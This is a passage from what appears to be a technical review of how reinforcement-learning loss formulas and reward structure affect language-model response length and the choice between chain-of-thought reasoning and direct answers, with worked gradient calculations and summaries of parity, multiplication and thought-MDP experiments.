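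Fatemi and colleagues give another reason why failure might lengthen responses, one that does not depend on the division. A negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in a rollout, including the end token, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. A positive advantage makes it more likely to stop there. However, their proof holds all the earlier tokens fixed. A real update on a wrong response of 1,000 tokens discourages stopping at the end, but it also discourages continuing at each of the 999 earlier positions. The proof doesn't show which effect has more influence on length.

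### Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward

GRPO shortened responses to problems the model could not solve, whereas PPO lengthened them. When every rollout in a GRPO group fails, the advantages are all zero and only the drift penalty remains. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same small model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems, and its outputs soon fell below 80 tokens. The model learned nothing about solving such problems under either algorithm.

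They suggest that short responses incur a smaller drift penalty. This explanation is tentative, since a model that starts as an exact copy of its reference has no drift to reduce. Their plot's caption also describes a collapse of the *minimum* response length, so perhaps not every response became so short.

Problems that are too easy cause a related failure. In a GRPO run on eight MATH problems, the training signal vanished once the model solved all of them, and progress stalled. In another run on eight such problems, responses to test questions got shorter during the first half of training while accuracy held steady or improved, but then both length and accuracy began to fluctuate.

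Groups with identical rewards are common in large datasets too. Mu and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem from two popular training sets and found that rewards differed within the group for only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other. These mixed groups still supply a training signal, which makes the problem harder to notice. Many recipes also drop the drift penalty and skip groups with identical rewards, so those groups have no effect. The collapse to 80 tokens is mainly a risk when training on small, one-sided datasets with the drift penalty.

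### Training in two phases

If failure lengthens responses and success shortens them, a developer could shorten responses by choosing which problems the model trains on, without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases. The model first trains on hard problems to become more capable, and its responses probably grow. It then trains on problems that it solves at least occasionally, which should shorten its responses.

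They tested the second phase on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, treating the models' earlier training as the first phase. Fewer than 60 steps of PPO training on only eight MATH problems cut average response length by 54% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one.

| Benchmark | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
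| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Accuracy fell by one to three points on every mathematics benchmark. The paper reports that accuracy held steady or improved, but the average over the four benchmarks rose slightly only because of a gain on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers also chose the saved versions of the models partly for their short responses. The result is still impressive for eight problems, despite the small loss in mathematics.

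It is less clear that the loss formula caused the shortening. In another experiment, Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. By the simple rule, training on the set with 84% failures should have lengthened responses, at least at first.

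The reward itself could explain this. These models began with very long reasoning chains, especially in their wrong answers. On MATH500, the smaller model's correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Much of that gap reflects the difficulty of the problems, since hard problems lead to longer responses and more errors. But long responses may also fail more often than short ones on the same problem, for example because they repeat themselves or hit the 20,000-token limit. If so, a correctness reward shortens responses under any version of the loss.

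### Counting every token equally

An alternative to GRPO's average within each rollout is to add up the losses of all tokens in the group and divide by the total number of tokens. The DAPO algorithm popularized this token-level loss, and *ARLArena* (2026) names it and GRPO's version as the two most commonly used methods. The last column of the table shows the weights it gives in the example of four rollouts. Each token in a long wrong answer is now penalized as much as each token in a short one.

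Counting every token equally gives longer rollouts more total weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that the correct rollouts in a group and the wrong ones, each taken together, are then weighted in proportion to their average lengths. If wrong rollouts average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 100, the wrong rollouts together get ten times the weight. They regard this as a bias and propose averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong rollouts separately.

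*VL Norm* (2025) instead tests whether the update matches the true gradient of the expected reward. By that standard, Dr. GRPO's constant divisor is unbiased, even though it too gives long rollouts more total weight. They get more weight because the probability of a long response is a product of more token probabilities, so the update has more of them to adjust. The divisors of GRPO and DAPO are biased because they change with the lengths of the rollouts. DAPO still weights every token within a group equally, so it has much less room to favour short or long rollouts. The imbalance that Huang and colleagues describe is better understood as a source of instability. In their experiments, models trained with the token-level loss usually had the largest drop in accuracy between their best point and the end of training.

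The base model affects how much the choice of formula matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) found that GRPO's loss, which is averaged over the tokens within each rollout, trained stably on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but not on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a purely pretrained model. On the pretrained model, wrong responses became much longer than correct ones. At the start of training, the lengths of its rollouts for a single prompt had a standard deviation of 110% of the mean, compared with 45% for the distilled model. Because GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, greater variation in length makes the token weights more uneven.

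Settings outside the loss formula can even reverse the trend in response length. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's default schedule, which collects rollouts for 512 prompts and then makes a series of updates on 32 prompts at a time. Response length and accuracy both began to fall. When they instead made a single update on each batch of 64 prompts, length rose throughout training and accuracy remained stable. The researchers link the decline to the default schedule's later updates, which use rollouts from an outdated version of the model. Shrinking responses can therefore be a sign that training is failing, so they are not enough to show that reasoning has become more efficient.

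### Sequence-level variants and LUSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that developers adopted because it is more stable for models that activate only part of their network for each token. It replaces the separate probability ratios of the tokens with a single ratio for the whole response $y_i$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

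Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities under the new and old versions of the model. The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. It also multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by $1/|y_i|$, which brings back the division by length.

According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, the division does more harm in GSPO because clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. When $s_i$ leaves the permitted band, the whole response drops out of the update. Developers commonly make the band narrower below 1 than above it, and this excludes wrong responses more often. Correct responses then dominate the update, and among these the division favors the short ones.

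Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that accepts images, was trained separately with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical conditions. GRPO made its responses longer, while GSPO made them steadily shorter. The proposed remedy, length-unbiased sequence policy optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the factor of $1/|y_i|$.

| Starting model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
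|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The token counts are averages on a validation set. Both algorithms used the same reward, which included a format term and a penalty for responses near the token limit.

Removing the division by response length made responses longer with LUSPO but shorter with Dr. GRPO. The change restores both the full penalty for long wrong answers, which shortens responses, and the full reinforcement for long correct ones, which lengthens them. The net result depends on which effect dominates the updates.

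### The change in length that remains

Response length still changes after these corrections, often by a lot. It rose at first under Dr. GRPO, and throughout training when Nohara and colleagues used the token-level loss with single updates. Responses also grew longer in nine of Zeng and colleagues' ten models, although their recipe did not divide by length. The formula can exaggerate growth, but these results show that it is not the only cause.

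None of the experiments gives a general figure for how much of the growth in response length comes from the loss formula. The comparisons that isolate the formula's effect involve models of at most 30 billion parameters, so we can't use them to determine how much of the growth in the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from its loss.

Some of the remaining growth in response length is not useful either. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the token-level loss scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 with responses of more than 12,000 tokens, while a version that Nohara and colleagues trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

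The training problems can affect response length more than the loss formula does. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained an image model with GSPO, without correcting its length bias, and the responses got shorter. When they added 17,000 mathematics problems to the training data, the responses got longer instead. They attribute the reversal to the more complex reasoning that these problems require. If longer responses to a prompt are correct more often than shorter ones, they have a higher average advantage, so the update makes them more likely even when the loss divides by length.

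## When training favours a direct answer over a reasoned one

Rewarding correct answers trains a model to favour either a chain of thought or a direct answer, whichever is right more often. The strength of this effect depends on how often the base model already uses each method, so an accurate method may never become common if it starts out rare. This section first calculates the effect for a model with two methods. It then uses two theoretical papers, one on learning from rare worked examples and one on agents that can pause to think, to help explain why one method starts out better and whether it stays better.

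### Two routes and one logit

Suppose a language model faces one kind of problem. It reasons first with probability $q$ and answers directly with probability $1-q$. It is right with probability $r$ when it reasons and $d$ when it answers directly, so $d$ is its direct-answer accuracy. Its expected correctness reward is

$$J = qr + (1-q)d = d + q(r-d)$$

Let a single parameter $z$, called a logit, set the probability of reasoning: $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=0$ the two routes are equally likely, and each increase of 1 in $z$ multiplies the odds of reasoning, $q/(1-q)$, by about 2.7. The slope of $q$ is $dq/dz = q(1-q)$. If $r$ and $d$ stay fixed, then

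$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(r-d)$$

Training moves $z$ in the direction of this gradient, which can also be derived by counting rollouts. Without GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and length, a reasoned rollout has an average advantage of $r - J = (1-q)(r-d)$. Multiplying this by $q$, the probability of a reasoned rollout, gives the gradient.

The sign of the gradient depends only on $r-d$, the accuracy of reasoned answers minus that of direct ones. If the model is right 80% of the time with a chain of reasoning and 30% without one, training makes reasoning more common. If it is right 60% of the time with a chain and 80% without one, reasoning becomes rarer, even if the chains look sensible. If the two are equally accurate, the gradient is zero.

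The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when the two routes are equally common and close to zero when either is rare, because a rare route supplies few rollouts to learn from. The table shows the effect on a route that is better by 0.5 but starts out rare. The last column gives the training time until the better route accounts for half of all responses. The time units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter.

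| Starting share of the better route | Size of the gradient at the start | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 216 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 2,026 |

If $o$ is the starting odds against the better route, the training time is $(2\ln o + o - 1/o)$ divided by the gap in accuracy. A route that starts ten times rarer needs eight or nine times as much training. This holds whether the model nearly always reasons and the better route is a direct answer, or the reverse.

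If a length penalty subtracts $c$ more from a reasoned response than from a direct one, the average reward for reasoning becomes $r-c$ and the gradient becomes $q(1-q)(r-c-d)$. Training then favours reasoning only where it improves accuracy by more than $c$. With $r=0.8$ and $c=0.15$, the model keeps reasoning on problems where $d=0.1$ and learns to answer directly where $d=0.7$. A token limit instead lowers $r$ itself, by cutting off some chains before the answer.

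### Why a correct direct answer must already be likely

The gradient is an average over all possible rollouts, but a real update uses only a small sample of them. Suppose 5% of a model's rollouts are direct answers and training uses groups of 16. The chance that a group contains at least one correct direct answer is $1-(1-0.05d)^{16}$, where $d$ is the probability that a direct answer is correct. The numbers here and in the next table are illustrations, not measurements.

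| Direct-answer accuracy $d$ | Groups with a correct direct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% |

At $d=0.01$, only about one group in 125 contains a correct direct answer, but 56% of groups contain at least one direct answer. Nearly all of these answers are wrong, and a wrong answer receives a negative advantage whenever any reasoned rollout in its group is right. Training is therefore likely to make direct answers even rarer long before it could improve them.

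A correct direct answer also earns little if the reasoned rollouts around it are correct too. Take a group with 15 reasoned rollouts and one direct answer:

| Reasoned rollouts that are right | Advantage of the direct answer if right | Advantage of the direct answer if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 0 | −3.87 |
| 14 of 15 | +0.26 | −2.65 |
| 7 of 15 | +1.00 | −0.88 |
| 1 of 15 | +2.65 | −0.26 |
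| 0 of 15 | +3.87 | 0 |

When reasoning nearly always works, answering directly can barely raise the reward and could lower it a lot. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to drop its chain of thought, even on problems it could answer at once, unless something penalises length. Groups with equal rewards don't affect the update, so *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which also used groups of 16, replaced them with new samples.

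So far all problems have been alike. If problems differ but one logit governs them all, the gradient depends on the average of $r-d$ over them. Suppose that on nine easy problems direct answers are right 97% of the time and reasoned answers 95%, and that on one hard problem direct answers are right 5% of the time and reasoned answers 60%. The average gap is +0.037, so reasoning becomes more common on all ten problems, although it slightly lowers accuracy on nine. A model that can tell the problems apart could learn a separate $q$ for each. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, which may be why *Anti-Length Shift* found that responses grew longer on questions the model already answered correctly every time.

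The least realistic assumption is that $r$ and $d$ stay fixed. Reinforcing a correct direct answer makes that particular answer more likely, which raises both $d$ and the share of direct answers. Reasoned rollouts likewise give the model practice at reasoning, so the route the model takes more often gets more chances to improve.

### More than two kinds of response

A model also produces responses that fit neither route well, such as reasoning that goes in circles or text that never reaches an answer. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) covers any number of routes. Each route $i$ has a fixed average reward $r_i$ and a share $w_i$ set by its own logit. The update to that logit is the route's share times its advantage, $w_i(r_i - J)$, where $J$ is again the average reward. The paper proves that when the rewards are not all equal, every route with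 less than the highest reward eventually disappears, and if two routes tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the larger share to the smaller keeps rising.

If the only two routes are equally accurate, training favours neither. This changes when there are also responses that are always wrong. Suppose that 30% of rollouts are reasoned, 10% are direct and 60% are always wrong, and that the first two kinds are both right 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.32, so both have an advantage of 0.48. The push on reasoning is 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144, while the push on direct answers is 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048. As the always-wrong responses disappear, reasoning takes most of their share because the base model used it more often to begin with.

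Reinforcement learning can favour a worse option at first if the better one starts out rare. In Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, one option earns 0.8 on average and another earns 1. When the option worth 1 starts out rare enough, the simulated policy learns the option worth 0.8 first and switches only if training continues for long enough.

To apply this to reasoning, suppose that 70% of rollouts fail, 28% are reasoned with an average reward of 0.8, and 2% are direct answers that are always right. The average reward is 0.244. The push towards reasoning is 0.156 and the push towards direct answers is 0.015, so reasoning grows much faster at first. Once no rollouts fail and 98% are reasoned, the average reward is 0.804. Reasoning then has a slightly negative advantage, and the push towards direct answers is about 0.004. The model will eventually switch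 to direct answers, but a developer who stops the run before then gets a model that reasons.

Chance also matters. Geodesic simulated twenty runs that each started with two equally good options in equal proportions. The runs ended with different proportions because whichever option happened to appear more often in the first few samples gained an advantage. The results varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. Two training runs from the same base model could likewise end with different amounts of reasoning, although Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

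### Predicting a trait from its starting share

Do real training runs follow this kind of equation? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a measured case, though for behaviours relevant to safety and alignment instead of reasoning. Its developers predicted how reinforcement learning would change a behaviour from its prevalence $\pi$ after supervised fine-tuning and its selective advantage $g$ under the reward:

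$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

If $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, this is the two-route gradient with $\pi$ in place of $q$ and $g$ in place of $r-d$. The factor of 2 appears when each route has its own logit, because one logit rises as the other falls. The developers fitted the constant $\kappa\eta$, which describes the training recipe, on one completed run. Before training, they measured $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen scored groups. Across 318 runs, prevalence and selective advantage together predicted gains in reward more accurately than prevalence alone.

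Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework quantitatively describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the paper checks it empirically on several training pipelines. The paper focuses mainly on pressures that spread misaligned traits, but whether a response contains a chain of thought also counts as a trait.

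According to the Beam report, a behaviour with $g$ near zero stays at its starting prevalence. But the Indic model's developers warn that a convention that no reward covers, such as writing in a language's own script, can disappear quickly during reinforcement learning. Perhaps the convention slightly lowers the chance of a right answer, so that $g$ isn't really zero. Or updates that improve something else may change it by accident, since everything a network does depends on the same parameters. Either explanation could also apply to a chain of thought that makes no difference to the reward.

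### Rare worked examples and the one-third threshold

The two-route model takes $r$ and $d$ as given. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study parity, a task where one can see why reasoning starts out more accurate. The input is a list of $n$ bits, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A short training example gives only the answer, while a long one gives the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, and so on up to the answer. For the bits −1, +1, −1, the short example is +1 and the long one is −1, −1, +1.

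The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token on a mixture in which a share $p$ of the examples were long. Each running product is the previous one multiplied by one more bit, which is easy to learn, but learning the whole product in a single step is thought to require exponentially many examples in $n$. A small, shallow transformer could represent the parity function in one forward pass, so the difficulty lies in learning it from data.

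After this pretraining, the models wrote a long response with probability $p$, and it was correct. The rest of the time they wrote a short response that was a coin flip. Their accuracy was therefore

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p+1}{2}$$

In the terms of the two-route model, $q=p$, $r=1$ and $d=\tfrac{1}{2}$. At $p=0.25$, the accuracy of sampled responses is 62.5%.

The result is quite different under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. When $p$ was below about $1/3$, greedy decoding produced short answers that were no better than chance, even after millions of examples. When $p$ was higher, the models reasoned every time and were always right.

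The threshold follows from the first two tokens. A long response always begins with $x_1$, and a short guess equals $x_1$ half the time, so the first token is $x_1$ with probability $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$. That is more than half, so greedy decoding writes $x_1$. The model then either continues with the next running product or stops. Given that the first token was $x_1$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

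Continuing is more likely only if $2p > 1-p$, that is, $p > 1/3$. Below this threshold, a model that can solve every problem appears unable to solve any, because greedy decoding never takes the route that works.

### How reinforcement learning multiplies the odds

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning at $p=0.25$, rewarding correct final answers. Greedy accuracy rose almost at once from chance to 100%, while response length rose from 1 token to 50, the number of bits. This happened with GRPO, with an older algorithm called REINFORCE and, in most settings, with STaR, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses. The REINFORCE loss in these experiments doesn't divide by response length, so dividing by length can't have caused the growth.

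The calculation is simplest for STaR. In one round, the model samples responses, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Long responses are always right and short ones half the time, so the share of long responses among those that remain is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If the model learns to reproduce this new mixture exactly, it starts the next round with $p'$ in place of $p$, and the odds of a long response, $p/(1-p)$, double each round. Starting from $p=0.25$, one round raises $p$ to 0.4, which is above the threshold, while starting from 0.05, it takes four rounds to pass the threshold.

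By the same argument, each ideal round multiplies the odds of reasoning by $r/d$ for any $r$ and $d$. Tsilivis and colleagues consider only tasks where reasoning is more accurate. If direct answers were right 90% of the time ($d = 0.9$) and reasoned ones 60% ($r = 0.6$), the odds of reasoning would fall by a third each round.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove both the one-third threshold and the doubling for a simpler model built from linear predictors, up to a small error that grows with each round. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$. This is consistent with the two-route gradient, under which a route ten times rarer takes about ten times as long, because each STaR round continues until the model has fitted the new mixture. The theorem allows each round more updates when long examples are rarer. The proof uses a reward that checks every step of the chain,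 though the experiments also worked with a correctness reward.

Reinforcement learning could make long reasoning more frequent only after the model had learned to produce it. When 5% of the pretraining examples were long, none of the three algorithms worked reliably after 20,000 steps of pretraining, but they succeeded more often after 50,000. When GRPO began too early, responses sometimes grew longer without the model learning to solve the task.

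With only 11 or 12 bits, some models eventually learned during pretraining to give the right answer directly, in a single token. Their direct-answer accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, so reasoning no longer had an advantage, even though the task and data were of the same kind as before. With more bits, learning to do this would have taken an impractical amount of training.

### Shortcuts and noisy steps

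In another experiment with 15 bits, Tsilivis and colleagues added medium-length examples that skip every other running product. The models learned the long examples first and the medium ones much later. After 5,000 steps of pretraining, reinforcement learning produced almost only long responses. After 50,000 steps, it produced a mixture of long and medium responses and also reached 100% accuracy.

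The researchers then subtracted a length penalty from the reward: $0.4$ times the response length divided by 15 tokens. Training from the later checkpoint produced an accurate, brief model. Training from the earlier one failed, which they attribute to the model not yet having learned the medium examples. The two-route model suggests that the reliability of long responses may also have mattered. A correct long response still received 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, against about 0.47 for a one-token guess, so training should have favoured a fully reliable long route. But if long responses were right less than about 87% of the time at that stage, guessing would have received a higher reward on average.

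Errors in the chain can also remove its advantage. In another variant, each running product in the training data was wrong with probability 0.1. Over many steps, these errors leave the final answer of a long example barely better than a coin flip, so $r$ and $d$ are almost equal and reinforcement learning should have no advantage to reinforce. Yet some combinations of algorithm and sampling temperature still produced a model that solved the task. High temperatures, which make sampling more random, tended to do worse. Presumably a lower temperature makes the model choose the correct step, which is more likely, more often, and this raises $r$ well above its value in the training data. So $r$ depends on how the model is sampled as well as on what it has learned.

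### From parity to school mathematics

Multiplication is a harder test because a correct direct answer is almost impossible to guess. Tsilivis and colleagues put the chance at $10^{-2n}$ for two $n$-digit numbers. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on multiplication problems, some with the working of the grade-school method and some with only the answer. When a quarter of the five-digit examples included the working, greedy accuracy rose from near zero after pretraining to close to 100% after GRPO, and the average response became longer. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned the grade-school method, and reinforcement learning did not help.

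The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which had only been pretrained, on half of GSM8K with the working removed from 95% of the examples. They then ran GRPO on the other half with groups of 32. The reward was mostly for a correct answer, with a few points for using the right tags.

The training signal can be noisy. In the first step, most of the 32 rollouts for one problem had a thinking block that was empty or held a meaningless phrase, followed by a guess. The only rollout with the right answer had "could not solve the problem" as its entire chain. GRPO would have strongly reinforced this lucky guess, and with it the habit of guessing. Over many groups, though, chains with real working did better.

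As its responses lengthened, the model soon matched the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on complete worked solutions. It then kept improving with responses that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, so it was probably drawing on its original pretraining.

The share of worked examples before reinforcement learning made a clear difference when it was very small:

| Share of examples with working | Result of reinforcement learning |
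|---|---|
| 0% | Only two of the starting checkpoints led to good accuracy, and their responses did not lengthen |
| 1% | Responses lengthened and accuracy improved from nearly all checkpoints; where length stayed flat, accuracy stalled at a low level |
| Larger shares | Accuracy improved consistently, to similar levels and with similar lengths |

These results support the claim that a small prior for reasoning can be enough, and that without one the outcome is unreliable. The two successes at 0% show that a model can also improve without longer responses, though Tsilivis and colleagues don't establish how. Instruction-tuned Llama models followed a similar pattern on MATH, but Tsilivis and colleagues believe those models had already trained heavily on MATH before release, so it is hard to say how much the experiment's examples contributed.

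### An optimal agent that never thinks

Parity favours reasoning in every respect. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) start instead by asking why an agent should ever think, given that thinking changes nothing in the world and earns no reward.

A *thought MDP* extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. In a standard MDP, an agent in a state $s$ takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In a thought MDP, the agent also has a thought state $\tau$, and its policy (its rule for choosing actions) depends on both $s$ and $\tau$. At each step it takes either an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes only $\tau$. In a language model, the thought state is the chain of thought written so far, and thought actions are the tokens that the grader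 ignores.

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards worth less: a reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts for $\gamma^k$ times as much. Hanna and Corrado prove that with such discounting an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose that it did, and that it took $k$ thoughts in state $s$ before reaching a thought state $\tilde\tau$ in which it acts. Its value at the start would be

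$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau)$$

which is less than $v(s,\tilde\tau)$. The agent could do better by taking at once the action that it would have taken after thinking. So the original policy was not optimal. (The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent could otherwise think just to put off a loss, and that a positive reward is always within reach.)

The argument relies on the agent being able to act well without the thought, but a network may be unable to compute the answer in one forward pass. Even an agent that could do so has to learn how, so Hanna and Corrado turn to policy iteration, which repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and then changes each choice to the one that looks best. They prove that if this procedure replaces an ordinary action with a thought leading to $\tau'$, then $v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau)$, meaning that the existing policy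 must already do better after the thought than before it. If the procedure chooses several thoughts in a row, each must bring a further improvement. Thinking stops when the next thought would raise the value by less than the delay lowers it.

Discounting thus acts like a length penalty. If a chain takes $k$ tokens, reasoning earns more than a direct answer when $\gamma^k r > d$, which is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of $c = r(1-\gamma^k)$ from $r$. Even a mild discount has a large effect over a long chain. With $\gamma=0.999$, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens earns only 0.37 of its undiscounted reward.

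Hanna and Corrado give a stricter condition for an agent that has to find rewards by trial and error. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability at least $p_0$ without a particular thought and at least $p_1$ after it, and has the thought with probability at least $p_c$. Thinking improves a bound on how hard the reward is to find if $p_c\,p_1 > p_0$. In the two-route model, this is roughly $qr > d$. If the base model reasons in 5% of its attempts and is then right 80% of the time, the condition holds only if its direct-answer accuracy is below 4%. The gradient still favours reasoning whenever $r > d$, even if the base model reasons too rarely to meet the stricter condition.

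### Thinking that emerges and fades

One of Hanna and Corrado's examples is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent has two thought states. It initially walks left, away from the reward, in the bad state and right in the good one. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the bad state first switches to the good one and then walks right. After four rounds, it walks right without thinking when near the goal but still thinks first when farther away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

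Thinking emerges because it is the quickest way to use an ability the agent already has. It fades first next to the goal, where stepping right brings the reward sooner than thinking beforehand. Once the agent steps right there without thinking, stepping right becomes a good option from the previous position too, and so on back along the corridor.

The initial policy determined all of this. If the agent had behaved equally badly in both thought states, switching between them would have had no benefit. Language models also seem to perform better in some thought states than in others, since Hanna and Corrado found that supplying the intermediate sums improved addition in all eleven models they tested.

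In a second example, reinforcement learning did not remove thinking. A small transformer first learned to imitate an agent that kept switching between two tasks on a 5×5 grid. After an output of "A", the agent went to the lower right corner, and after "B", to the upper left. Hanna and Corrado then used REINFORCE to train the transformer on a new task, going to the lower right corner and then to the upper left, with a reward of 1 for success. Outputting "A" or "B" had no effect on the grid, but it triggered behaviour the transformer had learned by imitation.

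The version that could output these symbols learned much faster than one that couldn't. At first, about 30% of its steps were symbols. The share then settled at around 15%, or about two symbols per 14-step episode, as training removed the aimless thoughts and kept the two useful ones. A trained agent wrote "A", walked to the lower right, wrote "B" and walked back.

The pretrained agent without the symbols also eventually began to learn the task, because ordinary moves could take their place. Two or three steps down in a row made the agent likely to continue towards the lower right corner. Agents without the imitation stage learned nothing, with or without the symbols.

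### What changes without discounting

Language model training usually has no discount ($\gamma=1$), so $\gamma^k=1$ as well. The proof that optimal policies never think then fails at its first step, because thinking before acting is as good as acting at once. A policy that thinks can be optimal as long as it eventually answers.

Thinking can still emerge, and more easily, because $r$ only has to exceed $d$ and doesn't have to make up for a delay. In the corridor, the agent would still learn to switch to the good thought state. But it would then reach the reward whether or not it thought first, and both options would be worth exactly 1, so the reward would not push it to stop thinking.

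The corridor example also differs from language-model training because policy iteration evaluates every option in every state, including options that the agent never tries. GRPO learns only from the rollouts that the model produces. Once a model reasons in nearly every rollout, it gets little training on direct answers, and its direct-answer accuracy can rise only as a side effect of other updates. Even if that accuracy catches up with the accuracy of reasoning, the gradient is zero, and the model goes on reasoning unless training also penalises length.

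## How often the base model is right without reasoning

A correctness reward favours reasoning only if reasoned answers are right more often than direct ones, so predicting the effect of training requires an estimate of direct-answer accuracy, $d$. This is hard to measure because many models write out their working even when the prompt asks for only the answer, and their score then includes part of the benefit of reasoning.

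### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured direct answers in two ways. A *requested* answer is what a model writes when the prompt asks for the final answer without any working. For a *forced* answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens, too few for a chain of thought.

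Much of the existing evidence comes from requested answers, where the model is only asked to answer directly, or from looser methods. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. Some studies are less likely to have this problem, such as that of Wei and colleagues, whose prompts included example questions followed by only their answers. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before GSM8K questions, the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

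Without examples, 29 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters gave answers longer than 16 tokens to an average of 43% of questions in both GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. To check whether the long answers contained reasoning, the researchers had another language model search 2,525 long and short answers for steps that the question did not state. It found such steps in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. These unrequested steps improved accuracy considerably. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with a full chain.

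One MATH-500 problem is to find the number that 10 can be multiplied by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When prompted for only the answer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct explained reciprocals for 84 tokens and gave the correct answer, 3/2. When prompted to think step by step, it took 218 tokens to reach the same answer. Its forced answer, 10 × 3/2, was wrong.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the 36 models in the study. Even with its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions when asked for the answer alone. It was 2.7 percentage points more accurate with a chain of reasoning than when it was asked for only the answer, and 16.0 points more accurate than when it was forced to give only the answer. The table shows its accuracy on a smaller sample of 100 questions per benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard contains logic and language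 tasks, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts from several supplied Wikipedia passages.

| Benchmark | Requested answer | Forced answer | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% |
| HotpotQA | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% |

### Which figure is closer to d

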